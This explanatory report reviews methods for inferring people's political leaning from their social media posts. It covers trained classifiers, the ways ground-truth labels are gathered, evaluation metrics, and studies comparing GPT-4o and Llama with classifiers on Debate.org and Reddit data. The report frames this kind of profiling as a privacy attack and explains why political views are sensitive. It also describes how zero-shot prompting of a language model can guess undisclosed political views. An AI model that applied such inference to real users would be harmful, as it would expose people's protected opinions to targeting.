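# Inferring political leaning from posts: language models, trained classifiers and privacy safeguards for assistants

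## What does it mean to infer political leaning from posts, and how is accuracy measured?

Political leaning is a person's party preference or place on a left–right scale. Inferring it from posts means guessing it from what someone has written online, even though the posts may not be about politics. Researchers have built programs for this since about 2010, mostly for Twitter and mostly in the United States, where the answer is usually Republican or Democrat. Those programs had to learn from posts by people whose politics the researchers already knew. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can attempt the same guess from a plain instruction.

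Many people keep their political leaning to themselves, and democracies protect that choice with the secret ballot, so that employers and officials can't punish people for how they vote. Preoţiuc-Pietro, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Binary Labels*, cite an estimate that fewer than 5% of people clearly state a political preference online. They suggest that some stay quiet for social reasons and others because their preference is too weak to be worth announcing. A program that guesses their leaning anyway removes that choice. Campaigns can then tailor messages to the guess, a practice called microtargeting, which became notorious in 2018 when it emerged that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the Facebook data of millions of people. European data protection law gives political opinions some of its strictest protection. Inferring political leaning also has scholarly uses.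 Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues (2023), in *Party Prediction for Twitter*, point to a large literature on misinformation and polarisation that depends on sorting users by party.

### Two ways to make the guess

This invented post mentions no party, politician or policy: "Took the truck in before church and the mechanic wants $900. Guess we're camping this year instead of flying."

A trained classifier is a program fitted to texts or users whose leaning is already known, and it starts by turning the post into numbers. The simplest way is to count words and ignore their order, which is why the field calls this a bag of words. Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues, for instance, reduced each person's whole posting history to the relative frequencies of 6,060 common words. The classifier then needs a rule for getting from counts to a party. In logistic regression, a standard choice that Vassar's *Gradient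 Descent* (2025), a set of lecture slides, sets out, the rule is

$$P(\text{Republican}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(w\cdot x+b))}$$

where $x$ is the list of word counts, $w$ holds one weight for each word and $b$ is a constant. Positive weights push towards Republican and negative ones towards Democrat. The formula squeezes the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Volkova, Coppersmith and Van Durme (2014), in *Inferring User Political Preferences from Streaming Communications*, used a rule of this form on Twitter users and put the line between the parties at 0.5.

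The program sets the weights using the labelled examples. It starts with arbitrary values, computes a probability for every example, compares it with the known party, and adjusts each weight to reduce the error. It repeats this until the error stops falling. Suppose the resulting weights are 0.8 for "church", 0.5 for "truck", 0.1 for "mechanic", −0.1 for "camping", −0.3 for "flying" and zero for everything else, including the constant. The weights for the post add up to 1.0, which the formula converts to a probability of 0.73, so the classifier outputs "Republican".

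Those weights are made up, but the one on "church" has some basis. In Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues' data, people who called themselves very conservative used a cluster of words including "church" and "bible" more than people who called themselves very liberal. The correlation was only 0.16, and the strongest for any cluster was about 0.25. Such a classifier therefore adds up many weak cues, and a short post contains few of them.

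Word counts also ignore context, so "I left the church" and "I love my church" score the same on "church". Instead of counts, the researcher can fit the decision rule to an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes for a passage so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Another remedy is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on labelled examples of one task. Pelrine and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a fairly small language model, on tweets labelled with their author's party. This report still counts models fine-tuned this way as trained classifiers, because they also need data from people whose leaning is already known.

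A large language model can skip that step. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a user's text and asked which of the two parties the writer's position was closer to. The instruction allowed only the two party names as answers and also asked for a confidence score from 1 to 5. For the truck post, a likely reply would be "Republican", with a confidence of perhaps 2. Any link the model makes between trucks, churchgoing and party comes from the text it was originally trained on. Researchers call this zero-shot use, because the model gets an instruction but no labelled examples. Lee and colleagues' second model, Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, was not quite zero-shot. It often got the answer format wrong, so they added two sample texts with answers, one on universal healthcare (Democratic) and one on lower business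 taxes (Republican).

Set up like this, both methods always assign a party, so the truck post gets one however weak the evidence is. The classifier outputs the same label whether it computes a score of 0.51 or 0.99.

Privacy researchers treat inferring political leaning with a language model as a case of attribute inference, which means working out a personal characteristic that someone did not state. In the formal definition from *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), an attacker puts a user's text $t$ into a prompt $P(t)$, and a model $M$ returns a guess $\hat{y} = M(P(t))$. The attack succeeds when $\hat{y}$ equals the true value $y$. The same definition covers plain facts such as age or location, but $y$ takes more work to establish for political leaning.

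### Where the right answers come from

A model can make a zero-shot guess about a user's political leaning without any labelled users, but researchers need labelled users to test the guess. They have obtained labels in several ways, and each selects a different group of users.

The most direct way to learn people's political leaning is to ask them. Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues paid 3,938 American survey participants three dollars each to rate themselves on a seven-point scale from very conservative to very liberal and share their Twitter names. This method reaches moderates and people who never post about politics. It still selects for people who join paid panels and are willing to share an account, and roughly two thirds of the participants were women. The analysis excluded the 399 who answered "apathetic" or "other" because they had no clear place on the scale.

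Party registration gives an official record. Pelrine and colleagues describe a study in which Pablo Barberá tested a method on about 42,000 Twitter users with known registrations. But each account has to be matched to a voter file, which is hard for anonymous accounts, and some American states do not register voters by party.

Profile statements are easier to collect. Debate.org, a now-closed debating site, had a profile field for party, and 3,511 of the 42,906 debaters in Lee and colleagues' source data (about 8%) had named one of the two main parties. On Twitter, researchers search profiles for words like "conservative" or "Democrat" and then check the matches by hand, because a profile reading "Can't stand liberals!" also contains a keyword. People who put a party in their profile are more interested in politics than most.

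Other labels are inferred from behaviour and are called proxy labels because the person never stated a leaning. For a second dataset, Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues counted someone as liberal only if they followed all four listed liberal politicians and none of four conservative ones, and applied the reverse rule for conservatives. This excludes anyone who follows politicians on both sides. *Does Twitter know your political views?* (2022) uses likes, leaving out users with fewer than ten likes for politicians' tweets and those whose likes split evenly between parties. It then applies each user's label to every tweet that user wrote. This is common practice but slightly odd, because tweets unrelated to politics are then treated as examples of party language.

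Lee and colleagues labelled Reddit users by whether they commented in r/Conservative or r/democrats. They removed users whose comments had negative scores on average, a sign that the forum's regulars disagreed with them, and sampled 1,000 from each side. They did not use comments from those two forums when inferring the users' leanings. To check the labels, five of the researchers read 50 comments from the forums and judged which side each writer was on. Their majority verdict matched the forum label 92% of the time. This is decent evidence that the comments sound partisan, but nobody asked the users how they identified politically.

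The last option is to have people read the posts and judge the user's leaning. Cohen and Ruths (2013), in *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter*, wanted ordinary users who occasionally talk about politics without declaring a side. They showed paid online workers up to ten tweets per user, picked by hashtags that politicians of both parties used about equally, and kept a user only if at least three of five workers agreed on a party. About 3% of the initial 10,000 random users remained. Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues object that such labels may be wrong. The method also selects only users whose leaning strangers can already see in ten tweets. Cohen and Ruths thought it virtually impossible to get good labels for users who never express a political view.

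### Scoring the guesses

Suppose a test has 50 Republicans and 50 Democrats, and a model sorts them as follows.

| | Model answers Republican | Model answers Democrat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual Republicans | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Actual Democrats | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of all guesses that are right, here 70 out of 100, or 0.70. It does not show that this model labels too many people Republican, but precision and recall do. Precision is the share of people given a label who belong to that group. It is 40 out of 60 (0.67) for Republicans and 30 out of 40 (0.75) for Democrats. Recall is the share of a group's members whom the model labels correctly. It is 40 out of 50 (0.80) for Republicans but only 30 out of 50 (0.60) for Democrats. Precision is the relevant measure for someone the model has labeled Republican, and that label is wrong one time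 in three.

The F1 score combines precision ($P$) and recall ($R$) as $2PR/(P+R)$. This is their harmonic mean, which is low if either one is low. Here F1 is 0.73 for Republicans and 0.67 for Democrats. Macro F1, the plain average of the two classes' scores, is about 0.70.

Accuracy and macro F1 are close when the groups are equal in size and the model is reasonable, but they diverge when one group is much larger. If a sample has 90 Democrats and 10 Republicans, a program that always answers "Democrat" has an accuracy of 0.90, even though it can't tell the two groups apart. Its macro F1 is only 0.47, because its F1 score for Republicans is zero.

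Two formulas go by the name macro F1. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) gives the version above as the common one. The other averages precision and recall over the classes first, then combines the two averages. In the example the two formulas give similar scores (0.697 and 0.704), but Opitz and Burst (2019) show in *Macro F1 and Macro F1* that the gap can reach 0.5 when a model's errors are lopsided.

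Random guessing between two equal groups scores about 0.5 on either measure, so a macro F1 of 0.70 is less impressive than it sounds. A trained classifier also has to be tested on people or texts that weren't used to train it, or it may score well by reproducing labels from its training data. Lee and colleagues split their data into five parts, trained their classifiers on four and tested them on the fifth, then repeated the process until each part had been used for testing. They scored the language models on the same held-out parts.

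### Whose posts, and how many

A text-level guess is based on one text, while a user-level guess is a single guess about a person based on all their texts. Researchers can make a user-level guess by pooling the words from all the texts first, as Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues did, or by guessing from each text separately and combining the answers.

The rule for combining predictions from a person's texts can change which party the person is assigned. Suppose a model labels three of a person's texts Republican, with confidence 2, 1 and 1, and two Democrat, with confidence 5 and 4. A majority vote labels the person Republican. Weighting each label by its confidence gives Republican 4 points and Democrat 9, which makes the label Democrat. Using only the most confident label also gives Democrat. Lee and colleagues tried all three rules.

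Combining guesses helps because their errors partly cancel. If each guess were right 60% of the time and the errors were independent, a majority of five would be right 68% of the time and a majority of 21 about 83%. But the errors for one person's posts tend to go in the same direction. For example, a Democrat who goes to church and drives a truck will keep mentioning both. Lee and colleagues' gains from simple majority voting were much smaller than independent errors would produce.

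"One text" can mean different things. Lee and colleagues counted everything a user argued in one Debate.org debate as a text, while on Reddit they combined all of a user's collected comments in one forum into a text. The average user had about six texts on Debate.org and 23 on Reddit. Studies also differ in how much of a person's history they use. Lee and colleagues used up to 100 Reddit comments per person, Cohen and Ruths used 1,000 tweets, and Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues used as many as 3,200. Volkova and colleagues found that guesses from 100 tweets were clearly more reliable than guesses from five.

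Accuracy can depend as much on which people are tested as on the amount of text. Cohen and Ruths found that one type of classifier was more than twenty percentage points less accurate on ordinary users than on politicians, even though they retrained it for each group. Published figures for different methods are therefore hard to compare unless someone tests the methods on the same users, as Pelrine and colleagues did. Barberá's method, which uses the accounts a person follows rather than their words, had been 78% accurate on the 42,000 registered voters. It was 96% accurate in Pelrine and colleagues' test, where all the users had party words in their profiles and followed at least one prominent political account.

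## How accurate are trained text classifiers?

The best trained classifiers correctly identify the party of Twitter users who state it in their profiles more than 95% of the time. Accuracy drops to about 55 to 70% for people who don't state their party, compared with 50% for random guessing. The accuracy a language model has to beat therefore depends heavily on whose posts it classifies.

Early papers mostly reported high accuracy. In 2011 Michael Conover and colleagues reported 95% on about 1,000 Twitter users, and several other teams reported around 90%. Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues point out that Conover's team chose users who had retweeted partisan hashtags, so the sample was unusually political. The 95% also relied on data about who retweeted whom. When the team used only the words of the tweets, accuracy was 79%.

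### Politicians and ordinary users

Derek Ruths had co-written one of those early papers, whose classifier was 93% accurate. Cohen and Ruths then reused its method, a support vector machine, to test how much that accuracy depended on the choice of users. A support vector machine is a program that finds the boundary that separates two groups of examples by the widest margin. Its inputs here were mainly the words, word pairs and hashtags that best distinguished Republicans from Democrats, plus a few counts such as how often a person retweeted.

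Cohen and Ruths tested classifiers on three groups of Twitter users, training a separate one for each group. The first group was governors, senators and representatives. The second was "active" users, who declared a political side in their profiles. The third was "modest" users, ordinary people whose political side paid workers had labelled from their tweets. Cohen and Ruths collected all the tweets in May 2012.

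| Group | Users | Accuracy | Accuracy of always guessing the larger party | Overlap between the two parties' topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians | 397 | 91% | 51% | 37% |
| Active users | 1,837 | 84% | 53% | 48% |
| Modest users | 262 | 68% | 60% | 61% |

The drop is worse than it looks, because 157 of the 262 modest users were Democrats. Always answering "Democrat" would have been right 60% of the time. The classifier beat that by only eight points, or by five if its accuracy was "barely 65%", as Cohen and Ruths say in their abstract. With so few users, the margin of error is about six points either way.

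The last column of the table helps to explain the drop. A topic here is a set of words that tend to occur together, and modest users from the two parties largely shared the same topics. Politicians also repeat party slogans, which ordinary people mostly don't do. By frequency, the hashtag #obamacare ranked fifth among the politicians, 128th among active users and 4,113th among modest users. Even the modest users were more political than average, since Cohen and Ruths dropped everyone who tweeted none of the study's political hashtags.

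Politicians are the easiest people to label for training a classifier, because their party is public knowledge. But when Cohen and Ruths trained on one group and tested on another, accuracy was only 54% to 72%. Politicians and modest users shared just 9% of their most predictive words and hashtags. Their text also gives a figure of 11% for the accuracy of a classifier trained on politicians and tested on modest users, but this is almost certainly a mistake. No accuracy in their results table is below 54%, and reversing the answers of a classifier that is wrong 89% of the time would make it 89% accurate.

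### People who describe their own politics

Strangers labelled the politically modest users and may have guessed wrong. Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people for their own political leaning. They compared the 3,539 survey recruits who placed themselves on a seven-point scale with 13,651 followers of partisan politicians.

They scored the classifiers by AUC (area under the curve). Suppose a classifier gives each person a score $s$ that is higher the more conservative they seem. Then

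$$\text{AUC}=P(s_{\text{conservative}}>s_{\text{liberal}})$$

for one randomly chosen conservative and one randomly chosen liberal. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking. AUC isn't accuracy, though people easily mix them up: Pelrine and colleagues, in their survey of the field, list one of this study's AUCs, 0.972, as an accuracy of 97%. A rough conversion is possible if the two groups are the same size and their scores follow bell curves of equal width:

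$$\text{accuracy}\approx\Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC})}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. The last column of this table applies the formula to the better of the two AUCs.

| Groups to tell apart | AUC from 500 word clusters | AUC from 234 political terms | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative and very liberal | 0.785 | 0.785 | 71% |
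| Conservative and liberal | 0.662 | 0.679 | 63% |
| Moderately conservative and moderately liberal | 0.581 | 0.590 | 56% |
| Followers of conservative and of liberal politicians | 0.891 | 0.972 | 91% |

With up to 3,200 tweets, the classifier was only slightly more accurate than a coin flip for people who call themselves moderately conservative or moderately liberal.

Politicians' followers were much easier to classify than the survey's respondents, so having more users to learn from is unlikely to be the main reason the followers' classifier did better. The team also ran the classifiers it had trained on survey respondents on the followers. The one trained on moderate conservatives and moderate liberals scored only 0.590 on people of that kind but 0.891 on the followers. The one trained on the two ends of the survey scale went from 0.785 to 0.928.

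Again, the difference was largely in how much people talked about politics. Political terms made up 2.6% to 3% of the words the followers wrote, about 0.8% of the words written by people at the two ends of the survey scale, and less than 0.4% of those written by people who called themselves plain moderates.

This study is more encouraging than Cohen and Ruths' about moving a classifier between groups. With political terms as the input, a classifier trained on the followers did about as well on the survey respondents as classifiers trained on the respondents themselves. With word clusters it did worse, most clearly at the ends of the scale. Transfer seems to depend partly on which words the classifier uses. Moderates were hard to identify whatever the training data, with a best AUC of 0.625.

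The team also tried to place people on the full seven-point scale. Always choosing the most common answer was right 19.6% of the time, and ordinary logistic regression was right 22.2% of the time. Their best model, which also learned which of the seven groups resembled each other, reached 27.6%. Most of the errors were only one step away from the right answer. A separate model, which left out the plain moderates, predicted how far left or right people were. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.369 with people's own descriptions of their politics, accounting for about 14% of the variation.

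### Registered voters

Party registration allows a much larger test. In *Less is more?*, Barberá (2016) matched Twitter accounts to voter files from 15 American states by name and location. He had party data for about 174,000 users and sorted them into Democrats, Republicans and people registered with neither party. His text classifier was a logistic regression on how often each of 34,092 words appeared in up to 1,000 tweets per person.

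The word-count classifier chose the right party registration from three options 51.2% of the time. Always answering "unaffiliated" would have been right 38.4% of the time. Three choices are harder than two, so the 51.2% isn't directly comparable with the figures above, but it's a weak result for a classifier with that much training data. The same word counts gave the right gender for 88% of users and the right one of three age groups for 68%, so tweets contain plenty of personal information but not much about party registration. Barberá's best model added emoji, profile words and followed accounts, and was right 51.9% of the time. It identified only 40% of the registered Republicans, and half of the people it labelled Republican weren't registered as Republicans.

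Barberá suggests that most users neither tweet about politics nor follow political accounts. He checked the claim about tweeting on a random panel of 500,000 American users. Over 19 months, 83% never used any of his keywords for seven issues, including health care, immigration and terrorism. His keywords left out candidates' names, so the share who never mentioned politics at all must have been smaller.

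Registration is also an imperfect measure of political leaning. Someone registered with neither party may vote Republican every time, but a classifier that answers "Republican" is marked wrong, which makes the 51.2% figure lower than it should be. On the other hand, the matching worked only for people who tweeted under their real names, and Barberá thinks his sample is probably more active and more interested in politics than the average Twitter user.

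### Following instead of reading

If people's words reveal so little, the accounts they follow might reveal more. Cohen and Ruths suggested this as a way forward. Barberá, in *Birds of the Same Feather Tweet Together*, had by 2015 developed what became one of the standard methods for it. The idea is that people prefer to follow politicians, journalists and news outlets close to their own views. The chance that user $i$ follows political account $j$ is

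$$P(i\text{ follows }j)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\left[\alpha_j+\beta_i-\gamma(\theta_i-\phi_j)^2\right]\right)}$$

$\theta_i$ and $\phi_j$ are the positions of the user and the account on a left–right line. The term $\alpha_j$ allows for popular accounts, $\beta_i$ allows for users who follow a lot of politicians, and $\gamma$ sets how much distance matters. If $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_i$ are zero and $\gamma$ is 1, a user half a unit away from a senator follows them with a probability of 0.44, and a user two units away with a probability of 0.02. The program uses only data on who follows whom to estimate the positions that best explain it. It needs no labelled users, although Barberá started the known politicians on their own side of the line so that left and right wouldn't come out reversed.

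The method works very well for politically committed people. Barberá matched 2,707 users to campaign donation records. Of the users placed right of center, 90% had given to Republicans, and of those placed left of center, 98% had given to Democrats. Overall, about 95% were on the expected side. But few people give money to a candidate, and Barberá had already restricted his sample to users who followed at least three political accounts and had tweeted about the 2012 presidential candidates. Pelrine and colleagues note that the method's 78% score on registered voters came from a much less restricted sample.

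Barberá's later test of 174,000 voters included people registered with neither party. In that test, a classifier that used only which well-known accounts people followed was right 51.8% of the time, hardly better than the 51.2% for one that used the text of their tweets. Following singers and football clubs reveals about as little about a person's politics as tweeting about them.

### The highest scores

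Pelrine and colleagues provide the best comparison of methods because they tested them all on the same people. From a stream of tweets about the 2020 American election, they selected users whose profiles contained words such as "conservative", "Trump", "liberal" or "Biden", and retrieved the full posts of about 14,000 of them. Political science students read 2,000 of the profiles and assigned each a party. The shared test set was the 655 of these users who had all the data the methods required. A second test relaxed that requirement and covered more users.

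The text classifiers learned to label each tweet with its author's party, and each person's label was then set by a majority vote over their tweets. One of these classifiers, POLITICS, is a version of RoBERTa trained further on news articles covering the same stories. The best method without text was label propagation, which starts from users whose party is known and spreads their labels along the links between people who retweet each other.

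| Method | What it uses | Accuracy, 655 users | Accuracy, wider set | Share of wider set it can classify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POLITICS, fine-tuned | Text | 97.8% | 95.5% | 100% |
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | Text | 97.6% | 95.4% | 100% |
| RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned | Text | 97.5% | 95.7% | 100% |
| Political terms, from Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues | Text | 92.4% | 84.7% | 100% |
| RoBERTa-base, not fine-tuned | Text | 86.7% | not tested | not tested |
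| Label propagation | Retweets | 97.2% | 95.7% | 91.2% |
| Barberá's method | Follows | 96.4% | 94.6% | 92.7% |

Results varied by around a point between repeated runs, so the order of the top few methods isn't meaningful. Fine-tuning improved RoBERTa-base by almost 11 points. The untuned version used labelled users only to learn a simple decision rule on top of its embeddings. A weak trained classifier of this sort is an easy baseline for a language model to beat.

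Text, retweets and follows predicted political leaning about equally well, but they differed more in coverage, processing time and collection speed. Text covers everyone who posts, whereas retweets and follows leave out 7 to 9% of the wider set of users. Retweets are much faster to process than text. Label propagation took one second, while fine-tuning RoBERTa-base took almost seven hours. Follows were slow to collect because Twitter's limits at the time allowed the team to retrieve tweets for about 343 users every 15 minutes, but follows for only about 14.

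The programs achieved these high accuracies on users who had already published their political leaning. Pelrine and colleagues also built a classifier that read only the profiles, and it was 96% accurate. They defend the ethics of their study by arguing that these people discuss politics openly and "would not assume their political affiliations are hidden". They also dropped 70 profiles whose party the students couldn't determine, including people who called themselves independent or apolitical. The test therefore included nobody without a side and hardly anyone trying to keep one private. A score of 97% on such users is weak evidence about the risk to someone who has never mentioned a party.

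The same caution applies to their transfer results, which look much better than Cohen and Ruths'. Label propagation that started only from politicians was 95.7% accurate on the public when it used retweets, and 97.4% when it used the accounts' followers. But these members of the public again had a party in their profiles, and the team didn't repeat the experiment with text. Label propagation also failed for some kinds of link. With mentions, accuracy fell to 58.2%, perhaps because people often mention politicians to attack them.

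### More parties and newer platforms

Almost all of these figures are for a choice between two American parties. Pelrine and colleagues also tried five Canadian parties, with less data per user. RoBERTa without fine-tuning was 65.3% accurate, and the best method, which used retweets and mentions, reached 76.5%. Much of the difficulty was in distinguishing parties on the same side. When the team merged the five parties into left and right, the accuracy of label propagation on retweets and mentions rose from 76.0% to 87.2%.

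Italy shows the same pattern. Fagni and Cresci (2022), in *Fine-Grained Prediction of Political Leaning on Social Media with Unsupervised Deep Learning*, used a neural network that groups users by their tweets without labelled training data. It placed 43% of users in the correct party out of eight, and 77% in the correct political camp out of three. They chose this method partly because trained classifiers do poorly on text from other sources. They cite a study in which classifiers trained on one of three sources (the Congressional Record, partisan media websites and political wikis) did poorly on the other two.

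Recent tests on ordinary users are hard to find, and Barberá's large test used tweets that are now more than ten years old. Newer text methods often avoid labelling people. *Quantifying Political Partisanship for Cross-Platform Analyses* (2026) describes one for Bluesky, Truth Social and X. It groups posts with similar embeddings into clusters, then places each cluster on the left or right using published bias ratings of the news outlets its posts cite. The scores can be compared across the three platforms, which is useful for studying political debate, but they don't directly measure which party people vote for.

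A language model's accuracy is hard to interpret on its own because there are so few recent results and such large differences between groups of users. It should be compared with a trained classifier's score on the same people, as Lee and colleagues do for Debate.org and Reddit.

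## Do language models beat trained classifiers on the same users' posts?

GPT-4o outscored all ten trained classifiers that Lee and colleagues ran on the same posts from Debate.org and Reddit. Its macro F1 was 0.03 to 0.04 above the best classifier's when given one text, and at least 0.10 above when given several texts by the same person. But the single-text lead was not significant on Debate.org texts about subjects other than politics. The ten classifiers were fairly simple, and none was a fine-tuned model like RoBERTa, which was 97% accurate on Twitter users who had a party in their profiles.

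### The users and their posts

The Debate.org archive runs from 2007 to 2018. In it, 1,735 users identified as Democrats and 1,776 as Republicans, and together they wrote 22,265 texts. Users filed each debate under one of 23 topics, such as religion, science or fashion. Lee and colleagues counted texts from debates filed under "Politics" as political and all others as non-political. Even the non-political texts argue for or against something, so they probably contain more opinion than an everyday post, such as one about a repair bill.

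Lee and colleagues labeled users by party alone, which is coarser than the data allowed. Debate.org profiles also had answers on 48 political "big issues", which *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) combines with users' declared ideology to estimate their political orientation. If a self-described Republican argued for gun control and legal abortion, the answer "Democratic" counted as an error, even though it was a sensible reading of the text.

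The Reddit data has 45,960 texts by 993 users labelled Republican and 999 labelled Democrat, based on which partisan forum they commented in. GPT-4o did about equally well on users whose comments were very popular in those forums and users whose comments were less popular, which suggests that the exact popularity cutoff didn't matter much. Reddit has no equivalent of Debate.org's 23 topics, so Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o assign each forum to one of them based on the forum's description.

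### From several texts to one guess

GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B labelled each text separately, and Lee and colleagues' three rules for combining a person's labels all amount to computing

$$S=\sum_i w_i s_i$$

where $s_i$ is +1 if the model labelled text $i$ Republican and −1 if it labelled it Democratic, and $w_i$ is the weight of that text. A positive total makes the person a Republican and a negative one makes them a Democrat. Majority voting sets every weight to 1, and confidence weighting uses the model's confidence score from 1 to 5. The maximum-confidence rule gives a weight of 1 to the texts that share the person's highest confidence score, and 0 to the rest.

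Suppose a model labels someone's comments on religion as Republican with confidence 5, and their comments on science, television and games as Democratic with confidence 4, 2 and 1. Majority voting gives Democrat, because three of the four labels are Democratic. Confidence weighting also gives Democrat, because the Democratic confidences add up to 7, against 5 for Republican. The maximum-confidence rule gives Republican, because it uses only the label with the highest confidence, which is the one for religion.

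On Reddit, GPT-4o scored about the same with the maximum-confidence rule as with confidence weighting. The first used an average of 2.4 of each person's 23 texts and the second used all of them, so most of the texts seem to have added very little to the guess.

### The scores

The ten classifiers pair five decision rules with two ways of turning a text into numbers. TF-IDF counts words but gives less weight to words that occur in many texts. Sentence-BERT turns each text into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. The decision rules are logistic regression, a support vector machine, naive Bayes (which treats each word or number as separate evidence and multiplies the probabilities), random forest and XGBoost. The last two combine many decision trees.

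This table gives the macro F1 for guesses from a single text, averaged over the five test folds. The column for trained classifiers shows the best score among the ten classifiers in each row.

| Texts | Best trained classifier | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate.org, all | 0.615 | 0.647 | 0.619 |
| Debate.org, political | 0.623 | 0.711 | 0.681 |
| Debate.org, non-political | 0.612 | 0.619 | 0.595 |
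| Reddit, all | 0.585 | 0.624 | 0.534 |
| Reddit, political | 0.659 | 0.776 | 0.670 |
| Reddit, non-political | 0.579 | 0.606 | 0.520 |

GPT-4o's lead was much larger on political texts (0.09 on Debate.org and 0.12 on Reddit) than on non-political ones (less than 0.01 on Debate.org and 0.03 on Reddit). On the non-political Debate.org texts, Lee and colleagues found no significant difference between GPT-4o and logistic regression on word counts. For someone who never posts about politics, GPT-4o's guess at their leaning from one text was only slightly better than a coin flip.

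Not every language model beat the best trained classifier. Llama-3.1-8B did worse on non-political texts from both sites and on Reddit texts overall.

The next table gives one guess per person. The trained classifiers used only majority voting.

| Texts | Best trained classifier | GPT-4o, majority | GPT-4o, confidence-weighted | Llama, majority | Llama, confidence-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
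| Debate.org, all | 0.574 | 0.674 | 0.692 | 0.646 | 0.655 |
| Debate.org, political | 0.583 | 0.727 | 0.737 | 0.701 | 0.710 |
| Debate.org, non-political | 0.577 | 0.632 | 0.650 | 0.612 | 0.619 |
| Reddit, all | 0.631 | 0.676 | 0.735 | 0.548 | 0.612 |
| Reddit, political | 0.661 | 0.776 | 0.783 | 0.675 | 0.686 |
| Reddit, non-political | 0.619 | 0.642 | 0.693 | 0.529 | 0.589 |

The table leaves out two slightly higher Debate.org scores for the random forest, 0.592 on political texts and 0.599 on non-political ones, because they look like a copying mistake. Both are identical to the random forest's single-text scores, including the margins of error. GPT-4o would still lead if the table included them.

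Lee and colleagues write that Llama also beat the trained classifiers at user level on Reddit. For all texts together, Llama did so only with the maximum-confidence rule, scoring 0.664 against the best classifier's 0.631. With the other two rules, it scored below 0.631.

### Why a full posting history gives a higher score

Lee and colleagues also report a user-level score of 0.799 for non-political Reddit texts on the full data, well above the 0.69 in the comparison with trained classifiers. The difference is likely due to how they divided the data into five folds.

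GPT-4o doesn't use the training folds, so the division can affect its score only by changing how many of a person's texts it is given. If each person's texts had been kept in one fold, the average over the five folds should have been close to 0.799. The lower score suggests that the data was divided by text, which scatters each person's texts across the folds. The average Reddit user had 21 non-political texts, so each fold would hold about four, and a guess from four texts is less reliable than one from 21.

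Two other results support this. The average user had only 2.5 political texts on Reddit, so a fold would usually contain just one per person, and a majority vote over one text changes nothing. Accordingly, GPT-4o scored 0.776 on political Reddit texts both per text and per user with majority voting. Lee and colleagues also tested half of the Reddit users separately, keeping each person's texts together. GPT-4o's single-text score there was 0.626, almost the same as the 0.624 in the comparison, but its user-level score with the maximum-confidence rule was 0.850, against 0.734 in the comparison.

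The user-level table therefore understates how well GPT-4o can do with up to 100 comments from one person. It probably understates how well the trained classifiers can do too, since they were also given only a fraction of each person's texts. The comparison doesn't include the classifiers' scores on full histories, so the size of GPT-4o's lead there is unknown.

### Was the comparison fair?

Dividing the data by text rather than by author probably helped the trained classifiers. If a prolific Republican debater's texts are in both the training and test folds, a classifier can learn to link that person's habitual words with the Republican label. It can then label their other texts correctly without having learned much about Republicans in general. GPT-4o wasn't trained on any of the folds, so it didn't have this advantage.

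Lee and colleagues repeated the Debate.org comparison with a random sample of ten texts from anyone who had written more than ten. They designed this check to address a broader worry about very active users, but it is also relevant here.

| Debate.org, single texts | All texts per user | At most ten per user |
|---|---|---|
| Best trained classifier, all topics | 0.615 | 0.572 |
| GPT-4o, all topics | 0.647 | 0.659 |
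| Best trained classifier, non-political | 0.612 | 0.577 |
| GPT-4o, non-political | 0.619 | 0.628 |

With the cap, GPT-4o's lead on non-political texts rose from 0.007 to 0.051. The near tie in the main comparison may therefore be largely due to a few prolific debaters who also appeared in the classifiers' training data. The cap also reduced the number of training texts, which could explain some of the classifiers' drop. But the best classifier, logistic regression on word counts, scored about the same per user as before (0.578, up from 0.574), so having less training data is unlikely to be the main cause.

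Other choices favoured the language models. Lee and colleagues used only majority voting for the trained classifiers, saying that these don't produce confidence scores, but most of them do. Logistic regression, naive Bayes, random forests and XGBoost output probabilities, and a support vector machine gives each text's distance from the boundary between the groups. If a classifier gives three of a person's texts probabilities of 0.52, 0.55 and 0.05 of being Republican, majority voting classifies the person as a Republican by two votes to one. Averaging the probabilities takes account of how strongly each text points to one party and gives 0.37, which classifies the person as a Democrat.

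The choice of aggregation method matters most on Reddit. GPT-4o's user-level lead over the best classifier there was 0.104 when its predictions were weighted by confidence, but 0.045 when both used majority voting. On non-political Reddit texts, the lead fell from 0.074 to 0.023. The Debate.org result is more robust, since GPT-4o still led by 0.100 with majority voting. It is unknown how much the classifiers would have gained from using their own probabilities. These may be less useful than GPT-4o's confidence scores, but using them would have been easy to test.

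Truncation may also have lowered the scores of the classifiers that used embeddings. By default, the version of Sentence-BERT in the comparison processes only the first 384 word pieces of a text, or roughly 300 words. Many of the Debate.org texts must be longer than that, since each covers a user's whole side of a debate. Unless the setting was changed or the texts were split, these classifiers never used the rest. The scores are consistent with this explanation, since word counts beat Sentence-BERT with all five decision rules on Debate.org but lost with all five on Reddit, where a text typically combines only a few comments.

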